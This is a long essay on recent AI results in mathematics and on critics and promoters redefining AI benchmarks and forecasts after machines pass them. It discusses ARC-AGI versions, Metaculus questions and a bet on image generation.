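Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left thousands of questions, many of them still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had found solutions that other people had already published. This was useful, but it fitted the sceptics' view. A month earlier Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had described working with GPT-5 on a proof (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model made mistakes, he explained what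 was wrong, and after a few rounds it gave him something useful. He thought it could help an expert get unstuck but "almost certainly" couldn't write the whole paper.

The first discovery to impress many mathematicians came on 20 May 2026. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the construction used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people substantially improved the result within weeks. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it the first result "produced autonomously by an AI" that he found exciting in itself (Ars Technica, *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem*, 2026).

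Patel had asked for a new connection between two fields that led to a discovery. This result is one, but in mathematics rather than medicine, and the model did not make the connection unprompted.

By August an OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems. One was a quantum computing question that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years in graduate school. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026), he wrote that this batch affected him in a way the earlier ones had not, because he cared deeply about the answers.

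### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that choosing a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. Khot conjectured that it is extremely hard to distinguish puzzles in which 99 per cent of the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which at most 1 per cent can. The conjecture implies that many practical optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

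Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), published the messages she sent him after reading OpenAI's proof. Proofs in this area rely on codes, which write information redundantly so that a few spot checks can reveal errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the standard ones. She also found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations, and needed another AI model's help to read it. She still thought a more natural proof might exist.

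People had supplied the conjecture and two decades of partial results. Dor Minzer of MIT and his students Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang had also proved a weaker, related statement, and they too had used a new code. When they heard rumours of OpenAI's proof, they wrote up their own in three days and posted it on 14 September, according to 返朴's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Inventing a code was therefore the kind of step that experts in the field take in original work.

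OpenAI's other results show how selective the headlines were. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so its 372 results represent progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the results as full solutions. It soon withdrew three and repaired 14. It published its prompts for only ten, so it is hard to tell how much guidance the model received on the rest.

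### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by not much more than √n. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to work on the hypothesis, and Claude produced a partial result on a related question. Anthropic reports that Claude offered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Two of the company's mathematicians checked them.

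One of them, Levent Alpöge, announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had them combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and guided them to the corresponding situation in number theory. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

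He gave one example. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis in which functions take the place of whole numbers. One such proof uses multiplicity, the number of times a function equals zero at the same point. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so the new proof imitates it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed the chain's length, about √X steps for a sum of length X, and Alpöge expected this alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

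By this account, Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach, and Claude supplied many of the ideas that made the approach work. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community has verified it. People have yet to absorb the proof, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected that mathematicians would probably need years to distil its ideas.

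### VP and VNP

Three days later Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which settled a question that Leslie Valiant had raised in 1979. It concerns two formulas for combining the numbers in a square table. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, a computer can find the determinant quickly because the minus signs let many terms cancel. Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the result, which is that for an n × n table, any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least about

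2<sup>c(log n)<sup>4/3</sup></sup>

steps, where c is a positive constant. This eventually exceeds n<sup>2</sup>, n<sup>3</sup> and every other fixed power of n. For more than forty years, nobody had proved a bound much above n<sup>2</sup>.

张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that, according to Anthropic, an internal version of Claude found a proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean. That paper lists Claude as its only author. OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours after Anthropic's.

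In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes both proofs as a difficult new compression step followed by diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Diagonalization dates from the nineteenth century, and Gödel used it in the theorem Penrose relied on. So the proofs recombine known ideas but also contain a step nobody had found before, as most important human proofs do.

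The same post mentions a paper by three academics, Khanna, Putterman and Song, on finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their method makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had then checked and simplified the argument. Their account is useful evidence because it does not come from an AI company.

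### Objections made after the results

Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave several reasons not to read too much into it. On 22 November, he wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it on its own. Alpöge's account confirms that Claude did not work alone, though it doesn't show that Claude couldn't have. The paper on VP and VNP, which Anthropic released the next day, refuted the objection if it is taken as a general claim that AI needs a gifted mathematician to steer it through a major proof.

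Marcus also described the proof as an amazing use of brute force, like Deep Blue's victory. All theorem proving involves some search, but there are far too many possible proofs for a program to check them all. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's October results took between 1 and 20 million tokens each. Only 21 per cent of those results were counterexamples, the kind of result that blind search is best at finding. The models must have been good at identifying promising steps, much as AlphaGo's first network was good at identifying promising moves.

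He added that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts. That was hard to reconcile with Alpöge's statement, which described new ideas. Moshkovitz had also reported a new kind of code six weeks earlier. Nobody can say yet how useful these ideas will be elsewhere.

Another doubt is that AI companies publicise whichever famous problems happen to be easy for AI. This worry is reasonable for a list of 372 successes out of 4,000 attempts. It is less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says was the challenge people most often named in advance as a warning sign.

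### Objections made before the results

Marcus predicted in 2024 that AI would improve faster in mathematics than in fields where answers are harder to verify. That forecast has held up, and it is a good reason not to assume that the models will soon make comparable discoveries in medicine. But the forecast is about the feedback available in a field, not a lack of originality in the models.

Wolf's standard also predates the results, and the proofs don't meet it. Valiant, Khot, Riemann and Erdős posed the famous questions, and no AI has yet founded a new branch of mathematics. His claim that models only fill gaps between known facts is weaker. Every proof connects known facts to a new one, so either the claim is false or it applies to human mathematicians too. Andrew Wiles did not pose Fermat's Last Theorem, but few people would call his proof unoriginal.

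Machines can also pose mathematical questions. In the 1970s a program by Lenat, who later founded Cyc, proposed conjectures about whole numbers, most of them already known. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes newer systems that sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and check the proof with little human help. No AI has yet posed a question that many mathematicians consider worth years of their time.

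A comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website argues that AI has made no progress on ideas whose value takes a century to establish. That may be true, but nobody could judge the claim on that timescale, and no living mathematician would meet the standard either. Someone who shares Wolf's view could instead predict that by 2035 no conjecture first stated by an AI will have been the main subject of fifty papers by people unconnected with the AI's developer. A much earlier deadline would be unfair, since the importance of Khot's conjecture took several years to become clear.

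## Changing the test after it has been passed

Some sceptics have always said that a creative mathematician must ask new questions. Others took up this standard only after machines began to prove new theorems. *Redefinition* means changing the test, the ability or the forecast after a machine has passed the test, so that one can go on saying that AI lacks something essential. It has four main forms:

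- *Repairing the proxy test*: the ability stays the same, and a better task replaces the old one. WinoGrande replaced the Winograd schemas in this way.
- *Narrowing the named ability*: the word stays the same but covers less. Early critics of language models complained about wrong answers to problems with several steps. Some now count an answer as reasoning only if the model worked it out without running code.
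- *Naming a new ability*: a critic grants that machines can prove theorems and says that what they really lack is the ability to ask good questions.
- *Giving up the claim that the ability blocks the outcome*: Hofstadter did this in 1996 when he said he no longer believed that chess required thought.

A forecaster can also replace the predicted outcome with a harder one. In 2022 LeCun said there were no self-driving cars, and in 2026 he said there was no level-five car.

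Only someone who gives up the claim admits that the forecast was wrong. The other changes may still be justified, because the old test may have been bad.

### The AI effect

People who work in AI have complained for decades that critics redefine intelligence after machines succeed at a task, and they call this the *AI effect*. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet, which taken literally means that no machine could ever count as intelligent.

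François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, sided with the critics. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and can probably learn many other things. That inference fails for a chess program because its programmers did the learning. Chollet concluded that skill at a single task shows that a machine is intelligent only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

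This argument is a good reason to be unimpressed by Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It is a weaker reason to dismiss GPT-3's score on the Winograd schemas, because nobody had built GPT-3 to resolve pronouns. Anyone who makes the argument should also describe a test that would count, as Chollet did in the same paper.

### When a passed test is a bad test

Psychologists faced this problem before AI researchers. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term *construct validity* for tests of qualities, such as anxiety, that no single observation defines. Researchers support such a test by showing that its scores relate to other measurements as their theory predicts. If a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl wrote, the test may not measure the quality, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. When a model passes a test of common sense and then gives foolish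 advice, researchers face the same three possibilities.

Chollet wanted the makers of AI benchmarks to establish validity by measuring how well success on the benchmark predicts success on real tasks. Few have done so. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only about 16 per cent included a statistical test for comparing models. It is also hard to infer abilities from the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that when researchers try to explain many benchmark results by a few underlying abilities, the "abilities" they find often just reflect the size of the model.

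So critics are sometimes right to reject a test that a machine has passed. Contamination and shortcuts are real, and they often come to light only after a high score makes people look. But a critic who rejects the test has to accept a consequence. By Bayes' rule,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability)

Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has the ability, and expects 90 per cent of systems with the ability to pass and 10 per cent of those without it. A pass then raises the chance to 90 per cent. If shortcuts turn out to let 70 per cent of systems without the ability pass, the same result raises it only to about 56 per cent.

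The correction also weakens the evidence from failures. Under the original assumptions, a failure counted 9 to 1 against the ability (90 per cent against 10). Under the new ones, it counts only 3 to 1 (30 per cent against 10). A critic who discounts the pass should therefore also give up some of the confidence gained from machines' earlier failures.

In this example, the critic still learns more from a failure than from a pass. They can consistently hold that any system with the ability must pass and that some systems without it will pass too, but they should say so before the result is known.

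Some claims about AI's limits are compatible with any test result. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that nothing in the design of neural networks makes them reason systematically. It cites their persistent difficulty with Chollet's puzzles as "precisely what the present analysis predicts". But it also describes techniques that make networks more systematic as "auxiliary hypotheses", so a network that solved the puzzles with such techniques would not count against the theory. The theory therefore does not predict networks' scores, though it may be right about their design.

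### Four questions to ask

Four questions help to separate a justified change from an excuse:

1. Did anyone name the flaw before a machine passed the test?
2. Would the critics have accepted the new test earlier, as a test of the same ability?
3. Does the forecaster record the loss?
4. Do the critics hold people to the same standard?

"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", co-written by designers of the test, does well on the third question because it uses the word "defeat" in its title. It does less well on the first because the warnings about the flaw had come from Hofstadter and Hovy. Marcus had trouble with the fourth question when he welcomed the Tower of Hanoi results, because he conceded that many people also fail with eight discs.

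A change to a test can fail one of these criteria and still be justified, because sometimes nobody notices a flaw until a machine exploits it. The forecaster should then say that the old forecast failed, and make a new forecast about the repaired test.

### Chollet's definition and the first ARC

Chollet's benchmark is the best case to apply these questions to, because its organisers have replaced the test twice and publicly explained why.

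He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula has many parts, but without the weights it amounts to

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Someone who plays a new card game well after two rounds therefore counts as more intelligent than a program that needs a million rounds to play equally well. Chollet offered this definition as a useful one, not as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that such learning is one manifestation of intelligence.

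The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1) had 1,000 puzzles, 400 for practice and 600 for evaluation, and Chollet kept 200 of the evaluation puzzles secret. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right within three tries. In one puzzle, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. The puzzles contain no words and require only knowledge that Chollet thought people are born with or primed to learn, such as that objects persist and that small numbers of things can be counted.

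An ARC score measures only one term in the formula, skill. Chollet tried to hold prior knowledge and experience constant by making every puzzle new and assuming little background. He wrote that AI systems with more extensive prior knowledge "should not be benchmarked using such a test". On a strict reading, that excludes language models, which have learned from much of the web. But he later cited their low scores as evidence that they lacked *fluid intelligence*, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, so he could not fairly exclude their high scores.

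He also said a machine that solved ARC as well as people do could learn, from a few demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require humanlike fluid intelligence. He called this "highly speculative" and warned that ARC might turn out to have shortcuts. His supporting evidence was that people's scores on similar tests predict their success at other things. This relationship does not necessarily hold for machines, just as a model that defines a concept correctly cannot necessarily use it.

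The human baseline initially rested on little evidence. Chollet reported that at least one of three "high-IQ humans" had solved each puzzle. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University gave the puzzles to 1,729 people online, who averaged 64.2 per cent on the public evaluation set.

### "Progress has stalled"

In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, a contest with more than a million dollars in prize money. Its website said that progress towards AGI had stalled and that new ideas were needed. This was a pegged forecast, since it held that AI would not reach AGI without the ability to adapt to new problems. ARC scores seemed to support the forecast, as four years of larger models had raised them only from 0 per cent for GPT-3 to 5 per cent for GPT-4o.

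Six months later OpenAI's reasoning model o3 passed the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it scored 75.7 per cent on 100 "semi-private" puzzles with six sampled answers per puzzle, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. The organisers keep these puzzles off the web but show them to companies' models during testing. On the public evaluation set, o3 scored 82.8 and 91.5 per cent with the same sample sizes, well above the online participants.

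The organisers now estimate that o3 cost about $26 per semi-private puzzle with six samples and $4,560 with 1,024, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle they had paid people. The o3 figures are estimates because OpenAI never sold this version of the model. The organisers' estimate of $66,772 for all 400 public puzzles, with six samples each, looks wrong. The tokens listed on their page would cost about $8,900 at the price stated there, and Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original cost of $6,677.

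Chollet's definition of intelligence includes efficiency, so it is fair to raise cost, which he had discussed in 2019. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency more than a thousandfold. But his formula counts knowledge and experience, which dollars per puzzle do not measure.

Chollet, who wrote the organisers' report, largely conceded that the forecast had failed. He called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" and said it fixed the main limitation of earlier models, which could not recombine what they knew to solve a new problem. He added that passing ARC did not amount to AGI, and that he had said so dozens of times that year.

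He kept the claim about new ideas and thought o3 confirmed it, because nobody could have got this result by making GPT-4 bigger. He has a point about GPT-4, but progress had not stalled. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, three months after the contest opened. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems an advance on a par with the invention of language models, and still said that AGI needed new ideas. Unless somebody specifies in advance what counts as a new idea, any success can be credited to one.

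### Harder puzzles, then games

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format and harder puzzles. The organisers tested it on more than 400 people. At least two of them solved each puzzle within two tries, and the average participant solved about 60 per cent. Chollet had expected that a smart person would score over 95 per cent and that o3 might score under 30 per cent. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored below 3 per cent.

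There was a good reason for the change. Simple programs that try one possible rule after another had scored up to 50 per cent on the first ARC, so a high score did not require much fluid intelligence. By December 2024, a combination of low-cost contest entries had reached 81 per cent.

Contamination was also a problem, because Chollet had wanted a test that nobody could practise for. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a Gemini model that correctly referred to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although its prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model could not have memorised answers to secret puzzles, but it had evidently seen a lot of ARC material.

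ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures only how many actions a player needs the first time they play a game. A system beats the benchmark if it needs no more actions than people do, averaged over the private games. The organisers calibrated the games with human players and report that people can solve all of them.

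AI did very badly at first, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scoring below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model that was otherwise so capable.

Part of the problem was the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that OpenAI's model did much better if the harness kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official one.

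ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The standard one passes on only the notes the model saves, while the "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning. The table's figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Reported (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
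|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. The adapter is the fairer comparison with people, since human players also keep their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms.

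AI systems also passed ARC-AGI-2. The best contest entry of 2025 had scored 24 per cent on the secret puzzles. Faisal reports that in December 2026 four teams scored above 85 per cent, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent. Entries had to run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that used a compressed open model and scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many small choices in design and training rather than to any one component.

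### Judging the changes to ARC

The organisers do well on the first question. Chollet warned of shortcuts in 2019 and began work on the second version in 2022, long before o3. By December 2024 he had started on a third version in a different format, so he did not create that version because a particular system had passed an earlier one.

Whether people would have accepted the new tests earlier depends on the version. ARC-AGI-2 is plainly a repaired test of the same ability. The games seem to test a new ability, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now says the older versions measured only "passive" fluid intelligence, a qualification missing from the 2019 paper. But anyone who accepted that paper's definition in 2019 would have had to accept the games, because the definition already covered tasks in which a system acts and gets feedback, and even used a video game as an example.

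The organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will address an "invention gap" with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Inventing something is different from learning a skill efficiently, so the test would measure a new ability. That ability may be worth measuring, but low scores would not revive the claim that AI lacks fluid intelligence as Chollet defined it.

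The organisers test people on every version, which is more than most benchmark designers do. They also record results openly, and said in September that GPT-6 Astra had surpassed the human baseline. In December 2024 Chollet had offered a rule for when to stop: AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The rule is clearer than most, but it doesn't specify how hard people have to look for such tasks or how long a task must stay hard. The first ARC lasted five years, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months if one counts the result with the adapter.

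It is also unclear what any version of the test measures. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that some definitions of AGI are so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, while Chollet's may be so tight that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. Some results from 2026 support this worry. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Few people would conclude that either system has a corresponding share of human fluid intelligence.

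Low scores were also misleading about whether a model could solve unfamiliar problems. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the games, according to OpenAI it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

### Promoters

People who treat a passed test as proof of the ability should answer the same four questions. Trinh and Le credited their models with commonsense knowledge based on a score not far above guessing. In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent software had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 100 per cent, and presented this as evidence of a "general-purpose architecture". The score came from the public games, which anyone can study while writing the software. Success on one set of games is also weak evidence that an architecture is general.

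Zeng and colleagues were more careful about a similar result. They labelled their 99 per cent as self-reported and limited to the public games, and explained that they had used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. Human players' games were not rerun in this way.

OpenAI disputed the harness when its score was low. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra then highlighted the score of 99.9 per cent and not the 62.7 per cent, as EconoTimes (2026) points out. However, the company had published its objection more than a month before the high score, and the objection was sound. But OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which the games do not measure.

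People who promote AI rarely say what they would have concluded if a model had failed a test. If a company would have blamed a low score on the test harness no matter which harness was used, its high score deserves no more weight than a critic's claim that no result could disprove.

### The cases compared

Each date in the table is when AI first clearly passed the test. The last column describes what the forecaster did afterwards, unless it names someone else.

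| Named ability | Blocked outcome | Proxy test | Passed | Redefinition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge (Bar-Hillel) | Unedited translation as good as a qualified translator's | Comparison with human translations | By 2025, for several language pairs | None; he died in 1975 |
| Intuition (Dreyfus) | Significant progress in complex games | Matches against top players | Chess 1997, Go 2016 | Harder outcome: activities tied to everyday life |
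| General intelligence (Hofstadter) | A chess program that beats everyone | Match against the world champion | 1997 | Gave up the claim in 1996 |
| Common sense (Levesque and colleagues) | Human-level accuracy on ambiguous pronouns | 273 Winograd schemas | 2019, within about two points of people | Designers gave up the claim; Sakaguchi's team repaired the test |
| Common sense on the road (various doubters) | A useful driverless taxi service | The service itself | 2024, in San Francisco | Harder outcome: level five (LeCun) |
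| Physical knowledge (LeCun) | Human-level AI from text alone | The object on the table | About 2023 | Narrowed to predicting the results of one's own actions |
| Understanding (Marcus) | AGI through scaling alone | 15 published prompts | 2023 | Repaired test: new prompts |
| Planning (Kambhampati) | Valid plans without outside help | Blocksworld problems in ordinary words | 2024 | Narrowed to models without training in reasoning |
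| Originality (various sceptics) | A mathematical discovery | An open problem that experts care about | May 2026 | Narrowed to work without an expert's guidance (Marcus) |
| Fluid intelligence (Chollet) | AGI | ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Repaired test, then a new ability for ARC-AGI-4 |

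## Bets and forecasting questions that use ability words

Many of the forecasters in the table could change their tests afterwards because they had never written down what would count against their forecasts. People who bet on a forecast, or post it on a forecasting site, have to agree on terms in advance. Decision analysts check such terms with the *clairvoyance test*. They imagine a clairvoyant who sees everything that will happen but cannot ask the forecaster what a word meant. If the clairvoyant could say whether the forecast came true, the wording is clear enough. "Paris will be hot tomorrow" fails, while "the weather station at Orly airport will record at least 30°C tomorrow" passes.

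### "AI will have common sense by 2030"

This forecast fails because the clairvoyant couldn't tell whether it had come true. The clairvoyant might see models giving good everyday advice to a billion people and beating the human average on trick questions, but occasionally miscounting the mugs in a photograph. Much of this has already happened, and people still disagree about whether AI has common sense. The clairvoyant also wouldn't know whether "AI" means the best system or a typical one, how many mistakes are too many, or whether "by 2030" includes 2030.

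A forecaster could instead write, "Before 1 January 2030, Epoch AI will list a model with a score of at least 95 per cent on SimpleBench." The clairvoyant could settle this by reading one web page. But someone who doubts that AI has common sense could accept the result and go on doubting, as the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge did. A question passes the clairvoyance test if people will agree on whether the event happened, even if the event has no bearing on what they disagreed about.

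### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

Metaculus is a website whose users forecast events and whose staff decide the outcomes under written rules. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the site's co-founder Anthony Aguirre described a single program that can do four things, "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human":

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
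2. Score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The program must also be able to explain what it is doing, so nobody can win by bundling four separate programs.

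According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the crowd's estimate for the arrival of a "weakly general" AI system moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and about a year later to January 2026. The question was still open in July 2026, with a median forecast of 3 September 2027. In May 2026 an OpenAI model had refuted Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, which is far more than the question's rules require.

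The Loebner condition has caused the most trouble. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* explains that four judges each questioned a bot and a person for 25 minutes, and that a bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. A bot that imitated a person perfectly would leave every judge guessing, so it would fool at least two of the four only 11 times in 16. A bot also has to hide what it knows. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway would more likely say "no idea" than give the exact figure. The contest ran once more, in 2019, without judges, and then ended.

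Metaculus administrators later interpreted the condition as an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges", but nobody is obliged to hold one. In 2025 researchers in San Diego had people chat for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and another person, and the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. This fulfilled Turing's 1950 forecast about 25 years late. But each Loebner judge had five times as long, so the result does not clearly meet the Metaculus condition.

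The Winograd condition became obsolete after a specialised model passed 90 per cent on WinoGrande and the designers of the original challenge stopped treating it as a test of common sense. People still misjudge whether the conditions have been met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises a post in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor, counted three of the four as met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. But the rules require a single system to meet all the conditions, and GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent on the original schemas, just short of the required score. One version of the rules also limited the training data to fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders cannot check this, and a model trained on much of the web probably exceeds the limit.

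By Mollick's count, only the Atari game remained. Models have finished longer games. Claude Fable completed Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra on Planned Obsolescence. But a company gains little by testing its model on a game from 1984, so the question could stay open because nobody runs the test.

Some related questions ended without an answer. In Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016), 72 forecasters gave a 33 per cent chance of significant progress. In *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (2018), which Aguirre also wrote, forecasters expected a best score of 88.7 per cent. No further contest took place, and Metaculus resolved both questions as "Ambiguous". The 88.7 per cent forecast was close to the 90.1 per cent that RoBERTa achieved in November 2019, but forecasters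 received no credit for it. Metaculus also resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which opened two years after the last Loebner contest, as "Ambiguous".

A forecasting question based on a benchmark score can still leave room for doubt. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) was about the first version of ARC and resolved on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's results. A question with almost the same title was still open in October 2025.

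### Alexander and Vitor on composing pictures

In June 2022, image generators often mixed up the parts of a scene. A prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick might produce an image with the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix most such mistakes. Vitor, a reader of his blog, blamed them on the lack of "an actual internal world model" and thought that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

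Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator, which Alexander could choose, would produce ten pictures for each of five prompts. One prompt asked for a library scene in the style of stained glass, in which a raven holding a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win $100 if three of the five prompts each had at least one picture that was "correct in every particular". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

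These terms come close to passing the clairvoyance test, but people looking at the same pictures still disagreed.

| Date | Image generator | Prompts passed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, 4 according to another writer |
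| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 according to Alexander |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won a three-year bet in three months. His readers protested. Staff at Surge, a company that labels data for AI developers, graded the pictures and thought that a bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe and that a red basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim. Two years later, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave it three because he saw no lipstick on the fox.

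GPT-4o ended the argument by getting all five scenes right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won and accepted one ball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. The graders' disagreements had mattered only when models scored near the pass mark.

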